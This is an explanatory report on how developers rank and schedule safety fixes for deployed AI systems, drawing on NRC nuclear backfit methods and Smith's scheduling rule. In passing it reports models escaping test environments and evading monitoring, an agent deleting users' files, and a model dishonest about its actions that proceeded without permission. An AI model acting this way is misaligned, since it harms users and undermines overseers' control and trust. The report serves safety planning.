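# Ranking and ordering safety fixes for AI systems already in use

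## What can be changed after an AI system is released

Developers of AI systems keep finding safety flaws in them long after release. A chatbot might be open to a jailbreak, a way of prompting it that gets past its safeguards, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) might tend to delete files that its user wanted to keep. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, build a fix and check that it works, and no developer has enough staff to do this for every flaw at once. People keep using the system in the meantime, so the developer has to decide which flaws to fix first and whether to change the AI model itself or add protection around it.

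Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something problematic, such as escaping a test environment or trying to get around monitoring. The number of separate flaws is probably much smaller, because one flaw can produce thousands of incidents and some of the incidents came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most have caused no known harm in the real world, but staff have to look at an incident before they can dismiss it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's review had gone more slowly than it would have liked. In March 2026 OpenAI also opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which takes outside reports of safety and abuse problems even if they do not count as security vulnerabilities.

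### The parts of a hosted system

Most well-known chatbots are hosted systems, meaning the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Users reach it through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The system also has other parts around the model. A system prompt is a text instruction that the model reads before each conversation. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and can block them. The developer also controls who may use the model and which tools it can use, such as a web browser or a user's files. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that many changes after release happen in these surrounding parts, while regulation mostly applies to the weights.

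Changing the weights usually takes longest. The developer has to assemble examples of better behaviour, train the model further and then retest everything it does. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and updated it eight weeks later, on 3 October, to make ChatGPT respond better to people in distress. Work on the update was already under way at launch. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced bad responses by 65 to 80%. Developers can go faster. In October 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, after 22 days with a version that flattered users less and gave shorter answers.

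New weights affect everything the model does, including its answers to requests that nobody thought to write a filter for. For the same reason they can damage things that have no obvious connection with the flaw. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new Luna made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. On a mental-health test it lost three points, where the standard error was about one. Engineers call this a regression: something that worked before a change and fails after it. (The new version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August.)

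The developer keeps the old weights, so going back to an earlier version can be quick. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days in April 2025, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. But the developer gets the whole old model back, including its faults. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains that undoing a change embedded in a model's layers requires restoring a full checkpoint, a saved copy of all the weights. Going back to the earlier Luna would recover the health scores but also bring back the flattery.

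A developer can edit a system prompt without training the model, and can write, test and release the new text within a day. Restoring the old text is just as fast. But the change may not reach everyone who uses the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that changes to the prompt in its Claude apps do not apply to the API, where customers write their own. A badly chosen prompt can also make a flaw worse. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, deleted users' files in a handful of cases. OpenAI found that prompts telling the model to be especially persistent made such behaviour worse, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

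OpenAI first responded to those deletions through permissions. The deletions happened when users had turned on a full-access mode and the model was running without a sandbox, which isolates a program's actions from the rest of the computer. OpenAI steered users toward safer modes and added further safeguards. A developer can quickly remove or restore a permission, and the restriction works regardless of why the model misbehaved, because a model can't wipe a home directory it can't reach. However, the restriction also stops any useful work the agent was doing with that access.

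Classifiers fall somewhere between prompts and weights. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), which describes a guardrail product for business customers, explains that machine-learning detectors take longer to update and need extra validation, because a retrained detector may flag a different mix of requests and interrupt customers' work. The developers therefore run a "shadow" version beside the live one to see what a new filter would block before it goes live, and they can switch back instantly. A classifier covers the kinds of request it was trained to recognise. If a harmful request gets past it, the model is as likely to answer as before.

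Access rules control who can use a system and which of its abilities they can use. A developer can ban an account in minutes, or give approved users abilities that it withholds from everyone else. OpenAI's *Changelog* records two such tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved cyber defenders in August 2026. Both measures leave the flaw in place for everyone who still has access.

Withdrawing the whole model stops all its flaws at once, at least on the developer's own servers. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023, *Deployment corrections*). Both were so new that hardly anything depended on them. Developers normally withdraw established models far more slowly. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for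 specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster.

### Retrofit, update, patch and rollback

An update changes a component itself, for example by retraining a model. A retrofit adds protection around a component without changing it. A patch is a small, targeted update or retrofit that ships between major releases. A rollback returns a system to an earlier version.

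Some real changes fit more than one of these definitions. When a developer retrains a filter but leaves the model behind it alone, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5, the change is an update for the filter, because its weights have changed, and a retrofit for the model, because its weights have not. Naming the component avoids the confusion. People who ask whether a developer "fixed the model" usually mean the model itself, which in this case was not fixed, because anybody who could reach it without the filter would find the same flaw.

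A learned prefix is a string of numbers, found by training, that the system puts in front of every input to steer the model. It counts as a retrofit under the definition because the model's weights stay the same and removing the prefix restores the original behaviour exactly. In practice it is closer to an update, because the developer has to train it, it can alter answers to harmless questions, and it fits only one set of weights, so a new model probably needs a new prefix. The definition classifies changes by what they alter, so it is a poor guide to how much work they take.

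Replacing a model with its successor is the hardest change to classify. When ChatGPT switches to a new model, ChatGPT has been updated, but the old model remains unrepaired and any service that still runs it is unchanged. Model names don't always show which services have switched. Anthropic gives every new set of weights a new name, but in August 2026 OpenAI had two sets of weights that were both called GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the new version, explains that ChatGPT received the August weights while the coding tool Codex kept the July ones. It seems best to count a replacement as an update for each service that switches and as no fix for the others.

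Successors can also introduce new flaws. When OpenAI compared that August version of Sol with the model it was replacing in ChatGPT, it found regressions on gore and disallowed sexual content. It retrofitted a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic sexual material from reaching users. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A developer that saves its fixes for the next model risks delaying them if that model does not ship on time.

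### What a fix costs

Part of the cost of a fix is staff time, and some flaws also require outside help. OpenAI, for example, worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on the October 2025 update. Computing costs depend on the kind of fix, since a developer pays once for a round of retraining but pays for a classifier each time it checks a request.

Because a change to one behaviour can break another, the developer has to retest far more than the behaviour it repaired. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers a single October update, includes separate evaluations for jailbreaks, images, health advice, factual errors, users under 18, obedience to restrictions and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, which it then follows against its user's wishes). Test results can also conflict. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse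 than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on live traffic. OpenAI released the model and said it would look into the disparity.

A filter that blocks harmful requests will also block some harmless ones, which can include requests from people doing safety work. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by AI agents in 2026, its staff submitted the attackers' commands to commercial models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model that they ran themselves.

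Changing a released model can also disrupt software that customers have built on its old behaviour. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the effects of updating the language model in a program that judges search results. Major overhauls caused severe losses on judgements the old version had got right, and minor updates generally caused fewer. When the new version was better, switching back could lose more correct judgements than switching forward had, so rollback can also disrupt customers' software.

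Withdrawing a model is more disruptive, because the old model stops responding. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software off models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Some of that software was probably idle, since only 40% of the late changes in a hand-checked sample were repairs to something in production. In one application, error handling hid the failure, and a breed identifier returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The typical repair added six lines of code for a simple application and nearly 700 for one built on a fine-tuned model (a copy that the customer had trained further). Repairs to fine-tuned applications were longer because the fine-tuning can't be transferred to a new base model.

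Late changes were less common when developers gave longer notice. For Anthropic's retirements, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of the changes came late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice. Kim concedes that moving off that interface meant rewriting code, which may itself have encouraged planning. But a developer that withdraws a model over an urgent safety flaw cannot give a year's notice, and should expect a figure closer to 89%.

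### Pinned versions and downloaded copies

Customers who worry about breakage can "pin" a model by requesting it under a name that always refers to the same version. The alternative is an alias, which the developer points to newer versions as they come out. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software built on language models, includes failure to pin. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* also advised customers to pin, and Anthropic typically moved its aliases to each new version within a week. Customers using an alias would therefore get a repaired model in about a week, while those who pinned would get it only when they changed the name in their code.

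Whether a fix reaches customers who have pinned a model version depends on which part of the system it changes. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a given name never change and that any new version gets a new name. The guarantee doesn't cover the safety classifiers or the router that directs requests, which can change around a pinned model. Pinned customers therefore get retrofits to these parts automatically, but not updates to the weights. This favours retrofits when a flaw is urgent. It also means that pinning protects a customer's software less completely than the usual advice suggests, because the filters can still change.

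Customers may not learn that a fix exists. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered versioned names, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. A fix on one host may also do nothing for people who use the same model through another. Amazon's Bedrock service still listed Claude 3 Haiku 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own API, and Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering by default to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own API serves without it.

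With open-weight models, which anyone can download, the developer loses nearly all of this control. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to use it, but it cannot delete the old copies, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to use a classifier with it. Safeguards trained into the weights offer little more security. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that all 21 leading open-weight models that researchers tested could be modified to bypass their protections. Freedom from outside control can also be useful, and it let Hugging Face finish its investigation. If a model's weights leak, the developer has no more control over the copies than if it had released them on purpose.

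### The "Deployment corrections" toolbox

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published an early classification of the options in September 2023. In it, O'Brien and colleagues sort what a developer can do about a dangerous model already in use into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. They expect developers to combine these. In one of their invented scenarios, a company finds that people are using its model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company cuts the number of prompts each user can send per hour, exempts pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and keeps the limit in place for several months while it tracks down the culprits.

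Most of the framework's options are interim mitigations, quick measures that reduce harm while developers prepare a lasting repair. Retraining is one option among many, with the caution that the common method, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them. The framework gives no repair times or costs for these options. It is aimed at catastrophes on the scale of millions of deaths, so it offers less help with everyday problems like flattery. It excludes open-weight models because nobody could enforce the restrictions on them.

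Developers are likely to hesitate before shutting down a released model. A shutdown loses them money, damages their reputation, and sends customers to competitors. A model also becomes harder to withdraw as more software depends on it. Proposed preparations include response plans, agreed triggers for a shutdown, and contracts that warn customers in advance that one could happen. Much of this work has yet to be done. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists tested playbooks for deciding when to revoke access or roll back a model among the things the field needs to build.

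## Ranking by risk, cost and time: the nuclear method and the arithmetic of ordering

AI developers have few agreed procedures for choosing between fixes, but nuclear regulators have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. A nuclear plant runs for decades, engineers keep finding weaknesses in its design, and any change to a finished plant is slow and expensive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had to decide which weaknesses its staff should work on and when it could force a plant's owner to make a change.

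### How the NRC ranked safety issues

In 1977 Congress told the NRC to draw up a plan for its unresolved safety issues. The NRC's *Appendix G*, a history of the programme, describes several early attempts at ranking them. Staff first sorted the issues by their own judgement of importance, and in 1979 tried a points system that mixed safety with factors such as deadline pressure. After the Three Mile Island accident that year they had many more issues, and they decided that the points were too subjective. The Commission approved a more numerical method in late 1983. Staff used it until 1999 and published the results in NUREG-0933. The programme handled about 836 issues in those years.

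Anything grave enough to need immediate action stayed out of the ranking, and the NRC dealt with it by sending plants a bulletin or an order. For the rest, staff estimated how much radiation exposure a repair would prevent and what the repair would cost. They measured exposure in person-rem. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and one person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. They then calculated

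R = C / (N × F × T × D)

where C is the total cost in dollars to the NRC and the industry, N is the number of reactors, F is the reduction in accidents per reactor per year, T is the average number of years the reactors have left, and D is the public's dose from one accident in person-rem. R is therefore the price of preventing one person-rem, and a low R means good value.

Staff looked at safety before they looked at R. They estimated how far the repair would reduce the frequency of core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel), and used R only when the reduction was neither very large nor very small:

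| Reduction in core damage, per reactor per year | R below $2,000 | R above $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | HIGH | HIGH |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | HIGH | MEDIUM |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | MEDIUM | LOW |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | LOW | DROP |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | DROP | DROP |

Staff were to make a strong effort to resolve HIGH issues as early as possible. They worked on MEDIUM issues when this did not interfere with HIGH ones. They stopped work on LOW issues, except to check occasionally for new information, and stopped all work on DROP issues.

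A hypothetical issue affects 40 reactors, each with 20 years left. A repair costs $300,000 per reactor, or $12 million in all, and cuts the chance of core damage by 5 in a million per reactor per year. Each accident would expose the public to 1 million person-rem, the NRC's figure for one of its mid-range categories of release. The repair therefore prevents 40 × 0.000005 × 20 × 1,000,000 = 4,000 person-rem, and R is $12 million ÷ 4,000, or $3,000 per person-rem. This puts the issue in the table's third row, on the expensive side, where the rank is LOW.

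That rank depends heavily on the $2,000 cut-off. The NRC set this figure in 1995 by multiplying a $3 million value of a statistical life by a health risk of 7.3 in 10,000 per person-rem and rounding to the nearest thousand. The value of a statistical life is roughly what people will pay for many small reductions in risk that together prevent one death. The current figure, $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars, uses $9 million and a cancer death risk of 5.8 in 10,000 (NRC, 2022). Even after adding roughly 55% for inflation between 1995 and 2014, the repair in the example would cost about $4,650 per person-rem. That is below $5,200, so the issue would be MEDIUM and staff would keep working on it.

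The figure may change again. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If the NRC dropped that assumption, its staff could no longer treat a thousandth of a rem to each of a million people as equal to one rem to each of a thousand.

Staff could also subtract the losses that a plant's owner would avoid, which they estimated at about $2 billion for a plant lost permanently. In the example, this credit could be as much as $8 million, which would lower R to $1,000, again enough for MEDIUM. An AI developer makes the same adjustment when it counts the lawsuits and lost customers it would avoid by fixing a flaw.

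The NRC knew its estimates were rough, which is partly why it set the HIGH threshold a hundred times above the LOW one. When staff were in serious doubt, they generally chose the highest rank that seemed reasonable. But they assessed each issue separately, so they could credit several repairs with preventing the same accident. For issues that involved human error, the estimated reductions may have added up to twice the total risk from human error. A developer would make the same mistake by building three filters against the same jailbreak and crediting each with all the harm prevented.

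After ten years the NRC compared the ranks with what had happened to the issues. Its *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (1993) reported that only 3 of the 27 resolved MEDIUM issues, and about half of the resolved HIGH ones, had led to regulatory action. The agency took this as a sign that it was spending effort on issues that produced no safety improvement, so it raised the thresholds. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, drew the opposite conclusion from similar numbers, complaining in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority issues without requiring anything. One was water hammer, a vibration that can rupture pipes. The NRC closed that issue in 1984 with no corrective requirements for operating plants, and POGO counted five water hammer events at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee.

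The numbers fit both readings. An issue may close without a new requirement because it turned out to be minor, because plant owners had already dealt with it voluntarily (which the NRC says happened in many instances), or because the regulator did not pursue it. Someone would have to check the closed issues at the plants to find out which explanation was most common. An AI developer that closes most of its flaw reports without a fix would need to do a similar check.

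The NRC replaced the four ranks with a screening process in 1999. The agency says it treated every issue that passed the screen as highly significant. Applicants for new reactor licences must still propose solutions to the old medium- and high-priority issues relevant to their designs.

### The Backfit Rule

The ranking helped the NRC decide what to work on. To make an owner change a licensed plant, the agency also has to satisfy the Backfit Rule, section 50.109 of its regulations. A backfit is a change that the NRC requires after licensing a plant, and it can involve equipment, design, procedures or the organisation that runs the plant. It may be a retrofit, such as a filter on an existing vent, or an update, such as a redesigned pump.

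The eCFR's *Backfitting* sets two tests. The NRC must find that a change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. A cheap change that barely improves safety fails the first test, even if it is good value for money.

The NRC doesn't have to apply either test when a plant doesn't comply with its licence, the rules or its owner's written commitments. It also doesn't apply them when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, and in that case it must order the change. It can then consider cost only when choosing between methods that would each be sufficient. If the danger is urgent, the NRC can act first and write up its reasons later.

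A lawsuit did much to shape the adequate-protection exception. The NRC added the cost test in 1985, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged it. Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* summarises the court's ruling that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what counts as adequate protection. The NRC adopted a revised rule in 1988, and NRC (1998) describes the rule in force a decade later as substantially the same.

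An AI developer could copy this structure by listing the harms it will fix at any cost and comparing costs with benefits for everything else. Deciding what goes on the list is the hard part. The Backfit Rule gives no number for adequate protection and lets the NRC redefine it. A developer would have the same freedom, usually without a court to review its decisions. The compliance exception is easier to copy. If a developer has publicly promised that its model won't do something, and the model does it, the developer should fix the flaw without a cost test.

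The rule also requires the NRC to consider how a backfit would fit in with other work at the plant, whether the extra complexity creates new risks, and whether the change is interim or final. If it is interim, the NRC must justify imposing it as an interim measure. The same practice would be useful for AI developers, who can easily leave a temporary filter in place for years.

It may become harder for the NRC to require changes to some newer reactors. The same presidential order told the NRC to set stringent thresholds for requiring design changes once construction has begun. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC responded in July by proposing amendments to Parts 52 and 53 of its regulations. The Backfit Rule is in a separate part, Part 50.

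### Three tiers after Fukushima

After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, an NRC task force recommended a long list of changes to American plants. The NRC staff had to decide where to start. Their proposal to the commissioners, *Prioritization of Recommended Actions To Be Taken in Response to Fukushima Lessons* (Borchardt, 2011), sorted the recommendations into three tiers.

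Tier 1 contained work that the staff thought should start without unnecessary delay, and for which the NRC had enough people with the right skills. It included reassessing each plant's earthquake and flood hazards. The agency put a recommendation in Tier 2 if it needed more technical study, depended on Tier 1 work, or needed experts who were busy elsewhere, according to an NRC press release. Tier 3 was for longer-term work, such as the task force's proposal that plants check their earthquake and flood hazards again every ten years. The NRC's *Program Plans for Tier 3 Recommendations* explains that staff put this proposal in Tier 3 because it was tied to the first round of checks, and they wanted to learn from that round before writing a permanent rule.

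A recommendation's tier therefore depended on when work could begin as well as on how much it would improve safety. This is sensible, because a team can't install a fix it doesn't yet know how to design. But it also means dangerous flaws can end up low on the list. The environmental group NRDC objected when staff moved better ways of adding water to spent-fuel pools, which hold used reactor fuel, from near-term orders to Tier 2. NRDC expected a delay of at least four years.

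NRC (2012) told a correspondent that it would start Tier 2 work after it had collected information from Tier 1 and the Tier 1 staff were free. So a Tier 2 item that was technically ready could still be delayed if Tier 1 overran. An AI developer with only one team that can retrain models would have the same problem. It should probably record whether a fix is waiting for knowledge or for staff, since hiring only helps with a staff shortage.

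### The dispute over filtered vents

One recommendation led to a long argument about cost. In a severe accident, pressure can build inside the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor, and operators may have to open a vent before the structure breaks. If the fuel has already melted, the escaping gas carries radioactive material. A filter on the vent would catch some of it. In March 2012 the NRC ordered reliable vents at 31 boiling-water reactors with two older types of containment, and its staff then studied whether to require filters as well.

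In November 2012, a paper by the NRC's staff set out several options, which NRC (2013) later summarised. Plants could install vents that would work even in a severe accident, or vents with engineered filters, or the NRC could develop a broader strategy to keep radioactive material from escaping. The industry and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety preferred a performance-based approach to filtering. Kearney (2013) reported in *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* that the staff accepted this would work but thought it would take too long. The staff instead recommended engineered filters, which they expected to be the quickest option to put in place.

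In March 2013 the commissioners voted 3–2 against ordering filters, according to Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013). They required vents that could withstand a severe accident and left filtering to a slower rule-making process. The chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, voted for the filters.

Accounts differ on whether the filters had passed a cost-benefit test. Wald (2013), in *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents*, reported that the staff could not justify them on a cost-benefit basis but thought them necessary because the risk estimates were so uncertain. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear (2014) quotes the staff recommending them as a "cost-benefited substantial safety enhancement". Both accounts can be true if the filters failed the test when staff counted only quantifiable benefits and passed when they included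 the rest.

An invented calculation shows why this was so hard to settle. Suppose a filter costs $15 million, the reactor has 20 years left, and the filter would prevent 1 million person-rem if an accident happened. At $2,000 per person-rem, the NRC's value at the time, the filter is worth buying if such accidents happen more often than 15,000,000 / (2,000 × 1,000,000 × 20) = 0.000375 times a year, or about once in 2,700 years. At $5,200 per person-rem, the break-even point is about once in 6,900 years. Even at the higher of these two accident rates, a group of 31 reactors would have only one accident every 86 years on average. Engineers therefore can't tell from operating records whether the true rate is above or below the break-even point, and have to estimate it from models of how the plant might fail.

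Person-rem also don't measure some of the harm, because a successful evacuation keeps people's doses low by emptying their villages. Macfarlane said that her visit to Fukushima had influenced her vote, and described deserted villages, fallow fields and unused industrial buildings. In the older NUREG-0933 rankings, staff generally made no separate estimate of property damage outside the plant and used dose as a proxy for it.

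AI developers have less evidence to work with. Nobody has an accident record for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and no single unit could measure all the harm. A break-even calculation may still be useful, because it narrows the question from whether a fix is worthwhile to whether the probability of the harm is above a particular number. If the developer can't show that the probability is below that number, there is a good case for making the fix. But a developer that applied this reasoning to every imaginable catastrophe would never fix the flaws that are hurting people now.

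### Smith's rule

The NRC's methods don't give a complete order of work. A team with five HIGH issues still has to choose one to start with, and the formula for R includes dollars but not repair time. Repair time matters because the other flaws keep causing harm while the team fixes one.

Decades ago, factory planners solved a simple version of this problem, with one machine, a list of jobs, and a cost for each week a job stayed unfinished. They divided each job's weekly cost by the number of weeks it would take, then did the jobs in descending order of the result. The University of Southern Denmark's *Scheduling, Timetabling and Routing* states the theorem that this order gives the lowest possible total cost. The online guide *Single machine scheduling*, by mghnasiri, credits the rule to a 1956 paper by W. E. Smith.

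It applies to AI with a repair team in place of the machine and weekly harm in place of the weekly cost. Suppose the team has three flaws to fix. It can measure their harm in any unit that allows a fair comparison, such as the number of users affected, weighted by severity.

| Flaw | Harm per week | Weeks to fix | Harm per week ÷ weeks to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 |
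| C | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Smith's order is B, C, A. The team finishes the fixes in weeks 1, 4 and 10, and the total harm is (5 × 1) + (9 × 4) + (12 × 10) = 161 units. Most people would probably start with A, because it does the most harm. If the team fixes A, then C, then B, it finishes them in weeks 6, 9 and 10, and the total is (12 × 6) + (9 × 9) + (5 × 10) = 203 units, which is 42 more for the same ten weeks of work.

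To see why, compare two neighbouring jobs. If the team does A before B, B waits an extra six weeks and causes 30 more units. If it does B before A, A waits one extra week and causes 12, so B should go first. The same comparison puts C ahead of A (36 units instead of 54) and B ahead of C (9 instead of 15). The three savings of 18, 18 and 6 add up to 42. Any order that breaks Smith's rule has at least one neighbouring pair that the team could swap to reduce the total.

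Smith's order lowers the total harm, but A causes 120 units of harm instead of the 72 it causes when the team fixes it first. If A affects children or people in a mental-health crisis, for example, a developer may reasonably refuse to make them wait. The developer can give harm to those people a greater weight, but it should set the weight before calculating the order, because afterwards it is tempting to adjust the weights until the preferred fix ranks first.

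The rule also works for a partly finished fix, as long as the team counts only the time remaining. After four weeks of work on A, two weeks are left, so its ratio has risen from 2 to 6 and it now comes ahead of B. The NRC's staff also considered how close an issue was to completion, but their factors included the resources already spent, which is harder to defend because past spending is irrelevant in itself.

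Estimates of repair time are often wrong, and large developers have more than one team. *Turnpike Heuristics for Stochastic Scheduling and Control of Queueing Networks*, a Georgia Tech project, studied jobs of uncertain length shared between several identical machines and found that Smith's rule was nearly optimal when it used expected times instead of exact ones. A developer can therefore use reasonable estimates, although a badly biased one could still put a flaw in the wrong place in the order.

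### Adding an interim mitigation

Suppose the team could spend half a week on an interim mitigation for A, such as a filter that removes three quarters of its harm. The mitigation prevents 9 units of harm a week for half a week's work, a ratio of 18, so it goes first. The team then fixes B, C and finally the rest of A.

| Order of work | Harm from A | Harm from B | Harm from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
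| A, C, B | 72 | 50 | 81 | 203 |
| B, C, A | 120 | 5 | 36 | 161 |
| Mitigate A, then B, C, A | 36 | 7.5 | 40.5 | 84 |

The total falls to 84 units, even though everything else now finishes half a week later. This is a large part of the case for repairing flaws in stages, as Microsoft does. Even a temporary mitigation can help. If it stopped working completely in the middle of week 5, just as the team began the durable fix, the total would be 138 units, still below 161.

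However, the mitigation also makes the durable fix look less urgent. A now causes only 3 units of harm a week and still takes six weeks to fix, so its ratio drops from 2 to 0.5. A worst-first team would have started with A and will now leave it until the end. A team using Smith's rule already had A last on this short list, but the lower ratio matters once new flaws arrive. Suppose a new flaw arrives every week, and each causes 1 unit of harm a week and takes a week to fix, giving it a ratio of 1. A would have come ahead of these flaws before the mitigation, but now it comes behind them. Since they arrive as fast as the team can fix them, the team never gets to A.

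Each of those choices is correct if A's remaining harm stays at 3 units a week. That is a risky assumption for a jailbreak, because attackers keep looking for ways around a filter, and the harm could return to 12 units a week while the durable fix is still at the back of the queue. A developer can guard against this by setting a date for the durable fix when it ships the mitigation, or by measuring the remaining harm regularly and moving A up the queue if that harm rises.

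### Where the rule fails

Smith's rule assumes that the team can do the jobs in any order. Suppose that it can't start on C until it has spent two weeks building a test environment. The test environment prevents no harm by itself, so its ratio is zero and a simple ranking puts it last, which forces C to wait behind it. The solution is to treat the test environment and C as one job of five weeks that removes 9 units a week. Its ratio is 1.8, just below A's, so the best order is B, A, test environment, C. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lawler, Queyranne, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) covers extensions of the rule to more complicated dependencies. The NRC handled dependencies more crudely in its tiers, by holding some recommendations back until others had produced results.

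The rule also assumes that each fix affects only its own flaw. If B's fix is a filter that also reduces C's harm from 9 units a week to 3, C's ratio drops to 1 once the filter is running, and A should come next. Fixing A before C would give a total of 125 units of harm, compared with 143 for the original order. A fix can also make other behavior worse, as when the less flattering GPT-6 Luna scored lower on health questions. Before ranking a fix, a developer should reduce its estimated benefit by the harm expected from regressions, and it should recalculate the order after each release.

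Catastrophic flaws are a more serious problem. A flaw with a 1 in 10,000 chance each week of causing 50,000 units of harm causes 5 units a week on average, the same as B. If both take a week to fix, Smith's rule ranks them equally. But B causes small harms that the developer can see and perhaps put right, while the other flaw may cause no harm until it causes something irreversible. The 1 in 10,000 figure is also likely to be a guess, and if the true probability is ten times higher, the flaw should rank far ahead of B. The NRC kept its most serious issues out of the ranking and required adequate protection regardless of cost. AI developers should probably do the same, and use Smith's rule only for the remaining flaws.

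Finally, the rule assumes that a flaw causes the same harm every week until the team fixes it. Many AI flaws do little harm while few people know about them and much more once somebody posts instructions online. Suppose the team has A, C and a new flaw, D, which takes a week to fix. D causes 1 unit of harm a week until somebody publishes it at the end of week 4, and 20 units a week after that. D's ratio is 1 based on its present harm, so the rule puts it last. The total harm is 259 units if the team follows the order C, A, D, but 157 if it fixes D first.

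If outside researchers have agreed to keep a flaw secret until a set date, the developer can plan around that date, but no simple ratio gives the best order. The guide by mghnasiri lists the closest standard problem, in which each job starts to accrue a penalty only after its deadline, as strongly NP-hard. This means no known method always finds the best order quickly for a long list. For ten flaws, a computer can find it by trying all 3.6 million orders, which is usually much easier than predicting when a flaw will leak.

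## Severity scales and repair stages at Microsoft and Anthropic

Smith's rule requires an estimate of the weekly harm from each flaw, but security teams rarely have one when they first read an outside researcher's report. They usually start with a severity scale instead. They match the flaw to a published description, assign it the corresponding grade, such as "Critical", and use the grade to decide how quickly to respond. Microsoft and Anthropic have both published scales for flaws in AI systems.

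### Microsoft's severity tables

Microsoft grades AI vulnerabilities as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, mostly according to what an attacker could do with them. These are some of the entries:

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Take another user's data or act on their behalf without the user clicking anything | Critical |
| Prompt injection | The same, but only if the user clicks at least once | Important |
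| Model theft | Extract the weights or design of a confidential model | Critical |
| Model theft | Extract the weights or design of a public model | Low |
| Input extraction | Make the model reveal confidential text that other users typed | Important |
| Membership inference | Work out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |

The severity grade for prompt injection depends on whether the victim has to do anything. The victim has no chance to notice an attack that needs no click, and the attacker can probably repeat it on many people. For model theft, the grade depends on how secret the model was. Microsoft doesn't count extraction of a system prompt as a vulnerability, and Anthropic takes a similar view of its own prompts, which it publishes.

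Microsoft's staff also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit. But its severity tables don't include the number of people exposed, so a no-click prompt injection is Critical however many users the product has. A team with several Critical flaws would have to look up the user numbers separately.

Every entry also assumes an attacker. An older Microsoft guide to sorting machine-learning flaws (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) likewise covered only deliberate attacks, although the research behind it had also dealt with accidental failures. GPT-5.6 deleted its users' files without anyone attacking it, and a Microsoft employee who received a similar report would find no obvious row for it.

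Microsoft has separate rules for harmful content. It lists categories such as self-harm, hate speech, election misinformation and help with chemical or biological weapons, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. It considers how detailed the answer was, whether the information was already available and how the user was interacting with the system. It doesn't rate the severity of these reports "at this stage". A reply that encourages suicide and a reply full of swear words are therefore both on the list, with no indication of which to fix first.

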